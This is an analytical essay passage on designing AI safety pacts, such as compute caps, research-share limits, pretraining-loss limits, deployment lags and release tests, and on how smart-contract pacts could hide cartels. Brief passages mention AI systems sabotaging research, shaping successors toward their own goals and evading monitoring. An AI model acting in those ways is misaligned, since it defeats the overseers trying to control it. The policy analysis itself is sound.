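Suppose A and B sign a safety pact that caps each company's total computing power at enough to serve 30 million subscribers. The pact has no terms on price, but both companies will charge $60. Neither gains by charging less, because it already serves as many subscribers as it can. If A raised its price to $61 while B stayed at $60, A would have 29 million subscribers and earn $1,769 million instead of $1,800 million. The cap therefore produces the cartel's result, and more reliably than the cartel could, because neither company has the computing power to serve 45 million subscribers. A commitment device would enforce this result even if it could not represent or detect prices.

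David Kreps and José Scheinkman explained the link between capacity and price in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983). Joseph Bertrand had objected to Cournot's model in the nineteenth century because sellers usually set prices, not quantities. If A and B could each serve the whole market, they would keep undercutting each other until the price fell to their costs, which are zero here. To answer this objection, Kreps and Scheinkman added an earlier stage in which the two companies build capacity and see each other's capacity before setting prices.

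They proved that each company then builds only enough capacity for the quantity it would have sold in Cournot's model, and that both charge the price at which customers buy all of it. A company that built more could fill the extra capacity only by cutting its price, and it would lose at least as much from the cut as it gained from the extra sales. In the example, each company builds capacity for 40 million subscriptions and charges $40, although either is free to start a price war.

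The companies in that model choose their capacities independently, but a pact lets them choose together, and ordinary price competition then leads to a price of $60. The model suits AI companies fairly well, because data centres take a long time to build and each company can roughly see what its rivals are building.

Kreps and Scheinkman's proof assumes that when the cheaper seller runs out, it has served the customers who value the product most. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that the result can fail if, for example, the cheaper seller serves customers at random. The cap of 30 million leads to a price of $60 under either assumption. With random service, A's sales at a higher price p would be half of 120 − p, so its earnings would still be highest at $60.

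The tightness of the cap matters as much as its form:

| Most that each company can serve (millions) | Price ($) | Each company earns ($ millions) | Customers' benefit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 35 | 50 | 1,750 | 2,450 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 800 |

A and B would profit from any cap between 20 and 40 million, whether or not it made anyone safer, so their support for one is poor evidence that safety requires it. A cap of 40 million or more has no effect on the price today, but it could later. If demand grew until the price was 180 − Q, A and B would each sell 60 million at $60 without a cap. A cap of 40 million would raise the price to $100, which is higher than the $90 a cartel would choose.

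High prices attract new sellers. If a third company joined under the same cap of 30 million each, the three would sell 90 million at $30. A and B would therefore prefer a cap based on each company's past compute use, which would allow a newcomer almost no compute.

### Capping only the share of compute spent on research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company cap the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable, without limiting the total. Each company would also publish a compute disclosure, an audited report of how it divides its computing power among uses.

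In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate the change with an example company. Capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Checking for misuse and other research, including safety research, each rise from 4 to 11 percent, while 7 percent stays idle. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

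A limit of this kind can lower prices. Suppose A and B are short of compute, and the 19 percent they devote to customers lets each serve only 25 million, which puts the price at $70. If they devoted 51 percent to customers, each could serve about 67 million, more than the 40 million it would choose to sell, so the price would fall to $40. A shortage is a realistic assumption, at least for one company, since *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. If A and B already had all the capacity they wanted, the price would stay at $40 and the freed compute could go to safety research.

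The research cap does not oblige a company to use the compute it frees to serve customers. Each company in the example earned $1,750 million when it was short of compute and earns $1,600 million with the freed compute in use, so both would be better off if they left the freed chips idle. But each would gain by switching on its own chips while the other held back, so they would need a second agreement to restrict sales. A cap on total compute would itself restrict sales, which the research cap alone does not do.

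Some freed chips may also be unsuitable. Gan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. This might happen with data centres built for training.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting a minimum share of compute for customers instead of a maximum for research. Under one option, a company would devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. A minimum for customers is almost the reverse of a cartel's output quota, because a company with spare chips has to lower its price until customers use them. But the minimum applies only to the compute a company has, so companies could still agree to buy fewer chips.

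Both kinds of share limit are hard on newcomers. Suppose an established company has a million chips and uses 640,000 for capabilities research, while a newcomer with few customers has 50,000 chips and uses 45,000 for research. A 15 percent cap would cut these amounts to 150,000 and 7,500, so the established company's advantage in research compute would grow from about 14 to 1 to 20 to 1. The newcomer may also have no customers to serve with its remaining chips, since it has not yet built a product. An exemption for companies below a certain size would solve most of this. Dean and Larsen include an appendix on applying the limits only to frontier companies, those with the most advanced models.

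### When a limit on research is a cartel

Even if sales do not fall, customers lose something because better models arrive later. Gan's economic model of an AI company assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it. Halving that compute therefore cuts the pace to about 71 percent, and reducing research from 64 to 19 percent of compute would cut the pace to about 54 percent of its earlier level. Gan adds that if research eventually no longer needs its compute, customers could have that compute too, so slower research also makes them wait longer for it.

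Gan also considers taking the extra compute for safety from customers instead of from capabilities research. Once that research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's compute, customers lose less for the same reduction in risk if the compute comes from research. At least one AI company seems to be past that point, since its 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. But the model includes only one company and a regulator, so it leaves out companies' own reasons for wanting to slow down.

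The two-company market illustrates those reasons. Suppose a company could spend $400 million a month on research to get a better model, for which every customer would pay $12 more. The table shows A's earnings and then B's, in millions of dollars a month, after any research costs.

| | B improves its model | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A improves its model | 1,536, 1,536 | 1,904, 1,296 |
| A does not | 1,296, 1,904 | 1,600, 1,600 |

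This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both companies improve their models and earn less than if neither had. A pact to skip the research would gain each company $64 million a month but cost customers $672 million, because they would miss a better product that competition would have brought for only $4 more. Customers would be worse off even though the pact doesn't fix prices or restrict sales, and the price would be lower than without it.

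In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement much like this. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, and a bigger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go further between refills. For over five years, the carmakers held technical meetings at which they agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, the distance a car could travel on one tank, and average AdBlue consumption. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

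The Commission had never before found that collusion on technical development alone was a cartel. It did not object to some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as standardising the neck of the AdBlue tank so that any pump would fit any car. Companies that share such a part can still compete to make the better car, but the agreements it did object to assured each company that its rivals would not try to clean exhaust better than it did.

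Like the carmakers' agreement, a cap on capabilities research gives companies assurance about their rivals. But the carmakers' agreement kept pollution higher than it might have been, while a safety pact is supposed to prevent harm. In the example, if both AI companies improve their models, customers gain $672 million a month and the companies lose $128 million between them, a net gain of $544 million. Stopping the research therefore benefits society only if the better models would have caused more than $544 million a month in expected harm. If they would have caused less, the pact is a cartel, even if it is called a safety measure. This calculation does not determine how the law treats a slowdown with a real safety benefit.

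### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

A cap on capabilities research needs a definition that companies cannot easily work around. Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. This includes:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering training data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company to help with any of these

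They admit that many cases are borderline, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot do much to advance capabilities with compute it has put in another category.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a good definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the restriction should still work if companies redescribe their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer one that leaves out narrow safety work, narrow product development and access for outside users. Their definition lets companies use their remaining compute to make models safer, and outside access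 spreads power as well as information about what the models can do.

In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would still rather count too much work toward the cap than too little. A company loses some useful compute if the definition wrongly includes harmless work, but if it wrongly excludes work that speeds up AI, companies will shift their research to that work and the cap will stop working. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, since misclassifying them makes little difference.

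This policy makes sense for slowing AI down, but it increases the cost to customers. Suppose A and B each spend $12 a month to serve a subscriber, and their engineers could develop a technique that eliminates that cost. Competition would then reduce the price from $48 to $40. The same technique would let the companies run more research on the same chips, so Dean and Larsen's definition would probably count developing it as capabilities research. A cap on that research could therefore keep the price at $48 instead of $40, even though it doesn't restrict current sales.

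The exemption for product development protects customers from some of this. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping it, along with the one for safety work, if the boundary proves too hard to apply. That would simplify the auditor's job, but a device meant to avoid market effects needs the product exemption more than any other exemption. A better option would be to keep a short list of permitted product work, such as fixing faults or translating an interface, and count anything doubtful as research.

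### Limiting pretraining loss

A limit on compute does not account for how well a company uses it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests measuring the models more directly by their pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Both are lower for better models. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

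Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. The limits would not restrict how many customers a company could serve, so the price in the example would stay at $40.

How soon such a limit would bind depends on how fast the loss is falling. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.05 below the best current model would take more than two years to reach at the old rate and about four months at the new one.

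Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and are rewarded for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

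Kaplan also objects that companies could cheat by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays almost as good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a company trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would be nearly as useful as before, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one.

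The last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

The gap these objections describe makes a loss limit less safe, but it also means the limit would restrict competition less than a research cap. Companies could still compete through reinforcement learning, and customers would keep getting better products. A limit that covered both stages would be safer but would restrict competition more. Kaplan favours tracking other measures alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A pact that limited all of these would come close to fixing the quality of every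 company's product.

A common limit on loss also treats leaders and followers differently. A company at the limit has to stop improving its pretrained models, while its rivals can catch up. In the earlier example, customers' benefit is $3,528 million a month when only A has the better model. It rises to $3,872 million when B catches up, because the companies then compete harder. Newcomers can catch up too, although none could overtake the leaders by pretraining a better model. A research-share cap tends to preserve the leaders' advantage, since the same permitted share lets a larger company do more research.

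Publishing scores can also harm competition, because collusion is usually easier when sellers know how good each other's products are and expect little to change. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could easily prepare a common test set. That would make the limit fairer, but it would also make each company's position clearer to its rivals.

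### Limiting which models can do research

A deployment lag restricts the use of AI in building AI. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag of a given number of months as a rule that a company may use only models at least that old for AI research, or newer ones that are no more capable. A freeze instead sets a fixed level of capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag of perhaps nine months, which would slow research and delay the point at which an AI system can sabotage that research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

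The effect on customers depends almost entirely on whether the lag covers them too. If the lag is internal only, a company can sell its new model at once, but its researchers have to keep using an older one. Customers lose only because the next model takes longer. A uniform lag also keeps the new model from customers. In the example, the better model benefits customers by $672 million a month, so a nine-month wait would cost them about $6 billion. The companies would also face less competition during the wait.

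An internal-only lag may also help newcomers. Those outside the pact can subscribe to the leaders' latest models and use them for research before the leaders' own researchers are allowed to. This is good for competition but bad for safety, so the pact would need to bar customers from using new models for AI research, without letting companies use that rule to refuse service to their rivals.

According to elifland and romeo, research caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and the two would work best together. They set aside political feasibility and focus mainly on how well each slows AI development. For a designer who also wants to protect customers, an internal-only lag has the advantage of not restricting any research done by people or older models.

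Under all three kinds of limit, companies can build up progress to use later. Larsen and colleagues explain that companies under a loss limit would keep discovering better training methods that they could not yet use. A company under a research cap could quickly move its compute back to research, and one under a lag would have more capable models waiting. When the limit ended, customers might get several improvements at once, which would recover part of what they had lost. But a company that broke the pact early would have these improvements before its rivals. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with time, and a deposit large enough at the start may become too small.

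### Requiring tests before release

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls such requirements safety gates and distinguishes them from limits on inputs such as compute, which are easy to measure and agree on but also seem fairly easy to game.

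A required test does not restrict sales of existing models, and it can leave companies free to compete on quality. If each company may release a model as soon as that model passes, a company that works harder on safety can release sooner than its rivals, so the pact rewards safety work. A rule that all companies wait until an agreed date removes that reward and guarantees each of them a period without new competition. A commitment device should therefore enforce the test but not a shared release date.

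Tests can still keep newcomers out. If a third company entered a market without caps, all three companies would sell 30 million subscriptions each, and the price would fall from $40 to $30. The newcomer would earn $900 million a month, so it would stay out if meeting the test's requirements cost more than that. A and B would then each continue to earn $1,600 million instead of $900 million. They therefore gain from an expensive test as long as their own costs rise by less than $700 million each. Charging companies according to their sales and letting an independent laboratory choose the tests would both help.

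The pass mark also determines whether a gate delays development or bans it. Lifland and colleagues prefer a rule that would require companies to keep the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe below a set level, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. A company could then advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety, so the rule would avoid restricting research that was not dangerous. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that judging such a risk is subjective. The assessors' opinion might determine which company could sell a better model, and a smart contract could do little except apply that opinion.

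### What each limit does to the market

Any effective limit on capabilities will affect competition, because a safety pact is meant to delay the more capable models that companies compete to sell. But a designer can avoid restricting sales, and should therefore reject caps on total compute. A cap on the share of compute used for research, with an exemption for small companies, would be a better starting point, perhaps with a minimum share for customers. An internal-only lag and tests that each company can pass in its own time would add protection with little further effect on current sales. The table compares each limit with having no limit, assuming that the companies obey it and make no other agreement.

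| Limit | Output | Price | Quality | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total compute | Falls if the cap binds, from 80 to 60 million in the example | Rises, from $40 to $60 in the example | Research and customers compete for less compute | Open if newcomers get an equal cap, nearly closed if past use sets it |
| Cap on the research share | Unchanged, or higher if compute was short | Unchanged or lower at first, but later cost savings may be delayed | Improves more slowly | Hard for newcomers unless small companies are exempt |
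| Minimum share for customers | Likely to rise | Likely to fall | Improves more slowly | Hard for companies that have few customers yet |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Unchanged | Little direct effect | Leaders' pretraining stops at the limit, while later training continues | Newcomers can catch up but not overtake through pretraining |
| Internal-only lag | Unchanged | Little direct effect | New models reach customers at once, but the next ones take longer | May favour newcomers outside the pact |
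| Uniform lag | Existing models unaffected | Companies face less pressure from new models | Customers wait for every new model | Newcomers can catch up with what is on sale |
| Tests before release | Existing models unaffected | Higher if the cost of testing keeps newcomers out | Some delay, shorter for companies that prepare well | Depends on the cost and on who sets the pass mark |

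## Restricting what the contract can say and who can change it

The companies need a way to write the designer's chosen safety limit into the device without also being able to write in a price. Most smart contracts use a general programming language, which can express any calculation, including one about prices. A restricted language has only a few instructions. The strictest kind is a form, where the device accepts only allowlisted fields and permitted entries.

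Blockchains already differ in what their contracts can express. *Marlowe*, by Lamela Seijas and Thompson, contrasts Bitcoin with Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts. Bitcoin's scripts can choose between two branches but cannot repeat a step, so every script ends, and anyone can estimate how long it will take. Ethereum's language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express anything a computer can calculate.

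### Why no test works for every contract

A designer might prefer to keep the general language and use software to reject any contract that enforces a price. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that no such software can be right about every contract. If a question about what a program does has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, then no program can answer it correctly for all of them. Software can easily check whether a contract contains the word "price", but a programmer can evade that check by calling the price "x".

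The reason is easiest to see with an example:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that can always tell whether a contract could ever fine a seller for charging less than $60.
2. Take any program P that might run forever, such as a search for a number with some rare property.
3. Write a contract that runs P and, if P finishes, starts fining sellers who charge less than $60.
4. This contract can fine a seller only if P finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether P finishes.

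Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

Ethereum charges a fee for each step of a calculation, which prevents a single transaction from running forever. But Lamela Seijas and Thompson point out that a contract can last for an unlimited number of transactions, so a search could continue from one to the next.

The theorem does allow a cautious checker, which approves a contract only if it can prove it harmless. Such a checker would reject some genuine safety pacts because it could not analyse them. If the contract language is small enough, the checker can analyse every contract written in it.

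### Small languages for contracts

Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, showed that a few building blocks can describe a large class of financial contracts. The University of Texas' *Finance Combinators* lists the blocks from a later version. "One" is one unit of a currency, "scale" multiplies it, "give" turns a right to receive money into a duty to pay it, and "truncate" ends a contract after a given date. "Cond" chooses between two contracts based on an outside fact. Each block has a fixed meaning, so a computer can work out what a whole contract means from its parts.

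Marlowe adapts this approach to blockchains, where the parties must deposit the money in advance. In a later paper, also called *Marlowe*, Lamela Seijas, Nemish and colleagues describe a version with only five constructs. A contract can make a payment, choose between two branches, wait for someone to act, record a value, or close and refund what is left. *The Marlowe platform*, by IOHK, the company that developed the language, explains that Marlowe has no loops and that every wait has a deadline, so every contract ends.

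A contract of this kind has a limited number of possible histories. If an auditor reports every month for a year, and each report can be "kept", "broken" or missing, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible histories, and a computer can check them all. Amounts of money have too many possible values to try one by one, so Lamela Seijas and colleagues use software that represents them with symbols instead of particular numbers. Before the contract starts, the software determines whether any sequence of events could leave the contract without enough money for a payment, and produces an example if one could.

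Such a check covers only the property that someone chose to test. In one of the paper's examples, Alice lends Bob 850 ada (a cryptocurrency) and Bob is supposed to repay 1,000 later. If Bob never repays, the contract closes and Alice loses her money. The contract would still pass the check, because it never attempts a payment without enough funds to cover it.

Marlowe can also express a cartel. IOHK's *Marlowe language guide* mentions the price of oil as a value a contract might record, and it treats an oracle as a participant who enters a number. Two sellers could write a contract in which an oracle enters their prices and either seller forfeits a deposit for charging less than $60. A computer could then verify that the contract would collect every fine correctly. A purpose-limited device therefore has to fix what each number means as well as keep the language small.

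Marlowe would still help the authorities in one way, by storing the remaining terms of each contract on the blockchain, where everyone can read them.

### A form for a safety pact

A first draft of a form for a safety pact might look like this:

| Field | What the members may enter | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Any items from a published list of compute measures and capability tests | Share of compute used for capabilities research |
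| Limit | For each member, a percentage with three decimal places | 15.000 for A, 15.000 for B |
| Audit source | The blockchain address that reports breaches | An independent auditor's address |
| Penalty | Any number of dollars | $400 million |
| Expiry | Any date | 31 December 2027 |

The form has no field for prices, customers or territories, so the members cannot openly write a market term. They can still abuse the form in at least three ways.

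#### Dividing a market with unequal limits

Suppose A and B both sell AI models to software companies and to drug companies, and each market works like the one in the earlier example. While A and B compete, each earns $1,600 million a month in each market, or $3,200 million across both.

They now sign a pact that limits A to a low score on a biology test and B to a low score on a test of how well a model finds software flaws. Each limit has a plausible safety reason, because the first skill could help someone make a biological weapon and the second could help a hacker. But drug companies need a model that is good at biology and software companies need one that is good at finding flaws, so the drug companies all go to B and the software companies to A. With a market to itself, each company sells 60 million subscriptions at $60 and earns $3,600 million, a gain of $400 million. Customers in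 each market lose as much as they would to a price cartel.

Requiring the same limit for every member fixes this, but limits can then no longer reflect real differences in risk. If A guards its models well against theft and B does not, a common limit will be too strict for A or too loose for B. The contract can still exempt small companies, but only through a general rule, such as one for any company with fewer than 100,000 chips, and not by listing them by name.

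Equal limits can still have unequal effects. A low limit on biology barely affects a company whose customers are all programmers.

#### Hiding a message in the limit

Companies A and B could use the device to negotiate a price, even though it never enforces one. Suppose A wants to suggest $60 to B without a phone call or an email that investigators might find. A can propose a research limit of 15.060 percent, and B can accept or reply with 15.055 to suggest $55. The last three digits hardly affect safety, because for a company with a million chips, the difference between 15 and 15.060 percent is only 600 chips.

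Information theory measures the capacity of such a channel in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A field with N possible values carries log₂ N bits. The last three digits of the limit have 1,000 possible values, so they carry about 10 bits, enough to encode any whole-dollar price below $1,000.

Bidders in a US government auction used three digits in this way. From August 1996 to January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 radio licences in 493 numbered local markets, and bidders could enter any whole number of dollars above a minimum. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between USWest and McLeod for market 378, Rochester, Minnesota. USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder at $287,000. McLeod had to pay more to get Waterloo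 back, and USWest used the last three digits of its bid to signal that this was because of McLeod's bidding in Rochester. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another licence that McLeod wanted, and USWest won Rochester.

Six of the 153 bidders regularly sent signals, using codes or retaliation, and they won about 40 percent of the spectrum. On the licences open to bidders of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. This evidence is circumstantial, and prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation kept prices down across the auction. In *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), the US Department of Justice accused three other bidders of using codes to reach agreements not to compete, and proposed settlements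 the same day.

To fix this, the FCC replaced typed bids with a menu, usually of nine amounts, which reduced the information each bid could carry from at least 10 bits to about 3. In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Bajari and Yeo (2008) compared four auctions and found signs that this change, and a later one that hid bidders' names, had made collusion harder. They caution that the auctions also differed in other ways.

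Even with the menu, bidders could signal without a code through their choice of licence. In a 2006 auction that used the menu, Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been the highest bidder. T-Mobile took Hawaii back and, in the same round, made its only bid for Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri. Cavalier recovered Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

For the safety pact, the form could offer limits of 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent, a choice that carries 2 bits of information. But the members could not set a limit between these values. If the evidence supports 12 percent, they have to choose 10 or 15, and for a company with a million chips, choosing 10 takes 20,000 more chips away from research than safety requires.

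How often the members can change the limit also matters. With weekly changes, they could send 104 bits a year, enough for ten three-digit prices. With quarterly changes, they could send only 8 bits a year, too few for one.

The other fields need presets too, because companies can hide messages in dates and codes. In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), the Department of Justice alleged that eight airlines negotiated fares through the shared database that sent their prices to travel agents. An airline could propose an increase by entering a higher fare with a future start date, and then postpone that date until its rivals entered the same fare.

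The airlines also used footnote codes to link one route with another. In April 1989, Delta offered a discount on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, but American wanted to limit such discounts to a few flights. American entered the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, a route important to Delta, and gave them the same footnote code and end date as its own Dallas–Chicago fares. Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. Some passengers then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket.

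The airlines settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement restricted individual fields in the database. It banned future starting dates and empty footnotes. It also banned pairs of footnotes with different codes but the same content, because an airline can send a message by choosing between two codes that mean the same thing to a customer. End dates could also help customers, so the settlement allowed them for sales that an airline advertised to the public.

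The form should likewise allow only one way to write each term. If the members could list its five fields in any order, their choice among the 120 possible orders could carry about 7 bits of information.

#### Importing a price from another contract

The draft form accepts any blockchain address as the audit source, including one that belongs to a program rather than a person. A and B could enter the address of another smart contract that reads their price lists and reports a "breach" whenever either charges less than $60. The device would then take a company's stake for cutting its price, although the form mentions only research compute. Even a complete check of the form would miss the price rule, because it is in the other contract. If A and B wrote that contract in a general-purpose language, no general test could reliably find the rule there either.

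To prevent this, the form should accept only auditors from a fixed list, each with its own cryptographic key, and should not allow references to other contracts or documents. Every definition then has to be in the pact itself.

The members lose some convenience because the pact cannot automatically adopt a laboratory's improved test or look up an exchange rate. Without exchange rates, it could not adjust if a $400 million stake in a volatile cryptocurrency fell to $200 million. That is less than the $304 million a month that A could gain in the earlier example by improving its model alone, so the stake would no longer deter A.

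Banning references also leaves other programs free to read the pact's public results and wrap further terms around it.

### A correct form can still serve a cartel

Even after these repairs, A and B can choose a permitted term for its effect on the market. For example, they might choose a 5 percent limit on research when the evidence shows that 15 percent is just as safe, because slower research spares them expensive competition, as in the earlier example of a pact to skip research.

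A checker can prove what the device will do with the stakes in every possible case, but it cannot show why the members chose 5 percent. Someone has to judge that choice against the evidence about risk. The members would have less room for abuse if an independent laboratory chose among the four levels, because they could no longer use the choice to send messages, although they could still lobby the laboratory.

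### How the rules of a running contract change

Amendments are the easiest route to function creep. If two companies can amend the contract to add a price field, they don't need to hide prices in the decimal places of another number. Police gained access to the EU's fingerprint database through an amendment to the law governing it.

Programmers get around the permanence of smart contracts by putting the money in one contract, called a proxy, and the rules in another. The proxy stores the address of the rules contract and runs the code at that address. Anyone who holds the upgrade key can replace the address and so change the rules that govern the money.

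*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 83,085 contracts on Ethereum and another blockchain, BSC, whose rules had changed in this way. Most upgradeable contracts may never change. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found upgrades in only 583 of 57,118 proxies with public code. Developers most often upgraded to add or change functions.

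In April 2026 a committee used an upgrade to move money without its holder's key. A thief had stolen about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and moved about a quarter of it to Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Any nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change its core contracts. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the Council added a function that let it impersonate the thief's account, transferred 30,766 ether to a frozen address, and then restored the original code. The Council did all of this in a single transaction, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026).

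Few people would object to the result. But Robby Greenfield, a commenter on Arbitrum's forum, pointed out that nothing limits the power to recovering stolen money, so the same nine people could move anyone's funds.

The case of Oasis, an app for managing cryptocurrency, shows that a power to upgrade a contract can be used for something other than its original purpose. A thief had deposited stolen funds there, and in February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis to help recover them. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* reports that Oasis added an outside party to its key holders, who then upgraded the proxy and took the funds. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, Oasis said its access had existed with the "sole intention to protect user assets". A competition authority might one day want the same kind of order to stop a cartel, so making a device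 impossible to alter also has a disadvantage.

### Controlling amendments

The members of a pact should not hold the upgrade keys. If four companies had three keys each and any nine keys could approve an upgrade, three of the companies could add a price field over the fourth's objection. A single outsider would be a poor choice too. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) treats it as bad governance for one account to control upgrades to an application with thousands of users. It would be better to divide the keys among bodies that do not profit from the pact, such as a safety institute and a consumer organisation, and give each a veto over new fields.

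Different changes also need separate powers. An emergency key might let its holder suspend the pact and return the stakes, but not alter any term. Someone who misused it could free the companies to race, which would be dangerous, but could not turn the device into a cartel. Arbitrum's Council doesn't have separate powers like these, since the power it used to freeze the money also lets it rewrite the rules.

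A waiting period gives outsiders time to read an amendment and object before it takes effect. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no waiting period for changes made by its administrators. In April 2026, attackers tricked members of its security council into signing approvals in advance. They made the exchange accept a worthless token as collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals, and took about $285 million in twelve minutes. A delay of even a few days would have given Drift a chance to notice the changes. But delays also hold up urgent repairs. Greenfield argues that Aave, a lending service caught up in the Kelp theft, could not adjust its settings in time because its users had to vote first.

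The safest version of the device would have no proxy, so nobody could change a pact once it had started. To adopt new rules, members would have to move their stakes into a new contract. Lamela Seijas and Thompson warn that errors in smart contracts can cause irreversible losses, and a permanent contract makes this risk worse. Having every pact expire after twelve months would limit the damage, because a faulty term would last a year at most and each renewal would need a fresh check. But a company about to overtake its rivals could decline to renew.

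An auditor also has to find out who can change the underlying blockchain. Arbitrum's Council moved the money out of an ordinary account that had no proxy of its own. After a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, most of the Ethereum network adopted an exception to its rules that moved the money back. Those who refused continued with the old record under the name Ethereum Classic.

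### Keeping up with technical change

A permanent pact with a short list of permitted limits is hard to abuse, but AI development may quickly make it outdated. At the recent rate of progress, companies would reach the pretraining loss limit from the earlier example in about four months. If the list could change only once a year, they might spend the other eight months under a limit that no longer suited the risk.

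The four research limits could become outdated too. If better methods made each chip four times as productive in research, a 5 percent cap would allow as much progress as a 20 percent cap had before, and the form would have no stricter level. The designer could add four lower levels at the start. Eight levels carry 3 bits instead of 2, but the extra bit is worth allowing because it lets the parties tighten the pact quickly.

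A designer can therefore let the level of the limit change often and the form's fields change rarely. An independent laboratory could move the limit up or down the list every quarter, while adding a new kind of measurement would require a new version of the form and a public review. Fields for prices, sales, customers and territories would stay off the form in every version. If the companies discovered a dangerous ability that no test on the list measures, the device could not limit it until the review was over, and until then they would have to rely on a government order or on each company's restraint.

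## Restricting what the device can observe and which penalties it can impose

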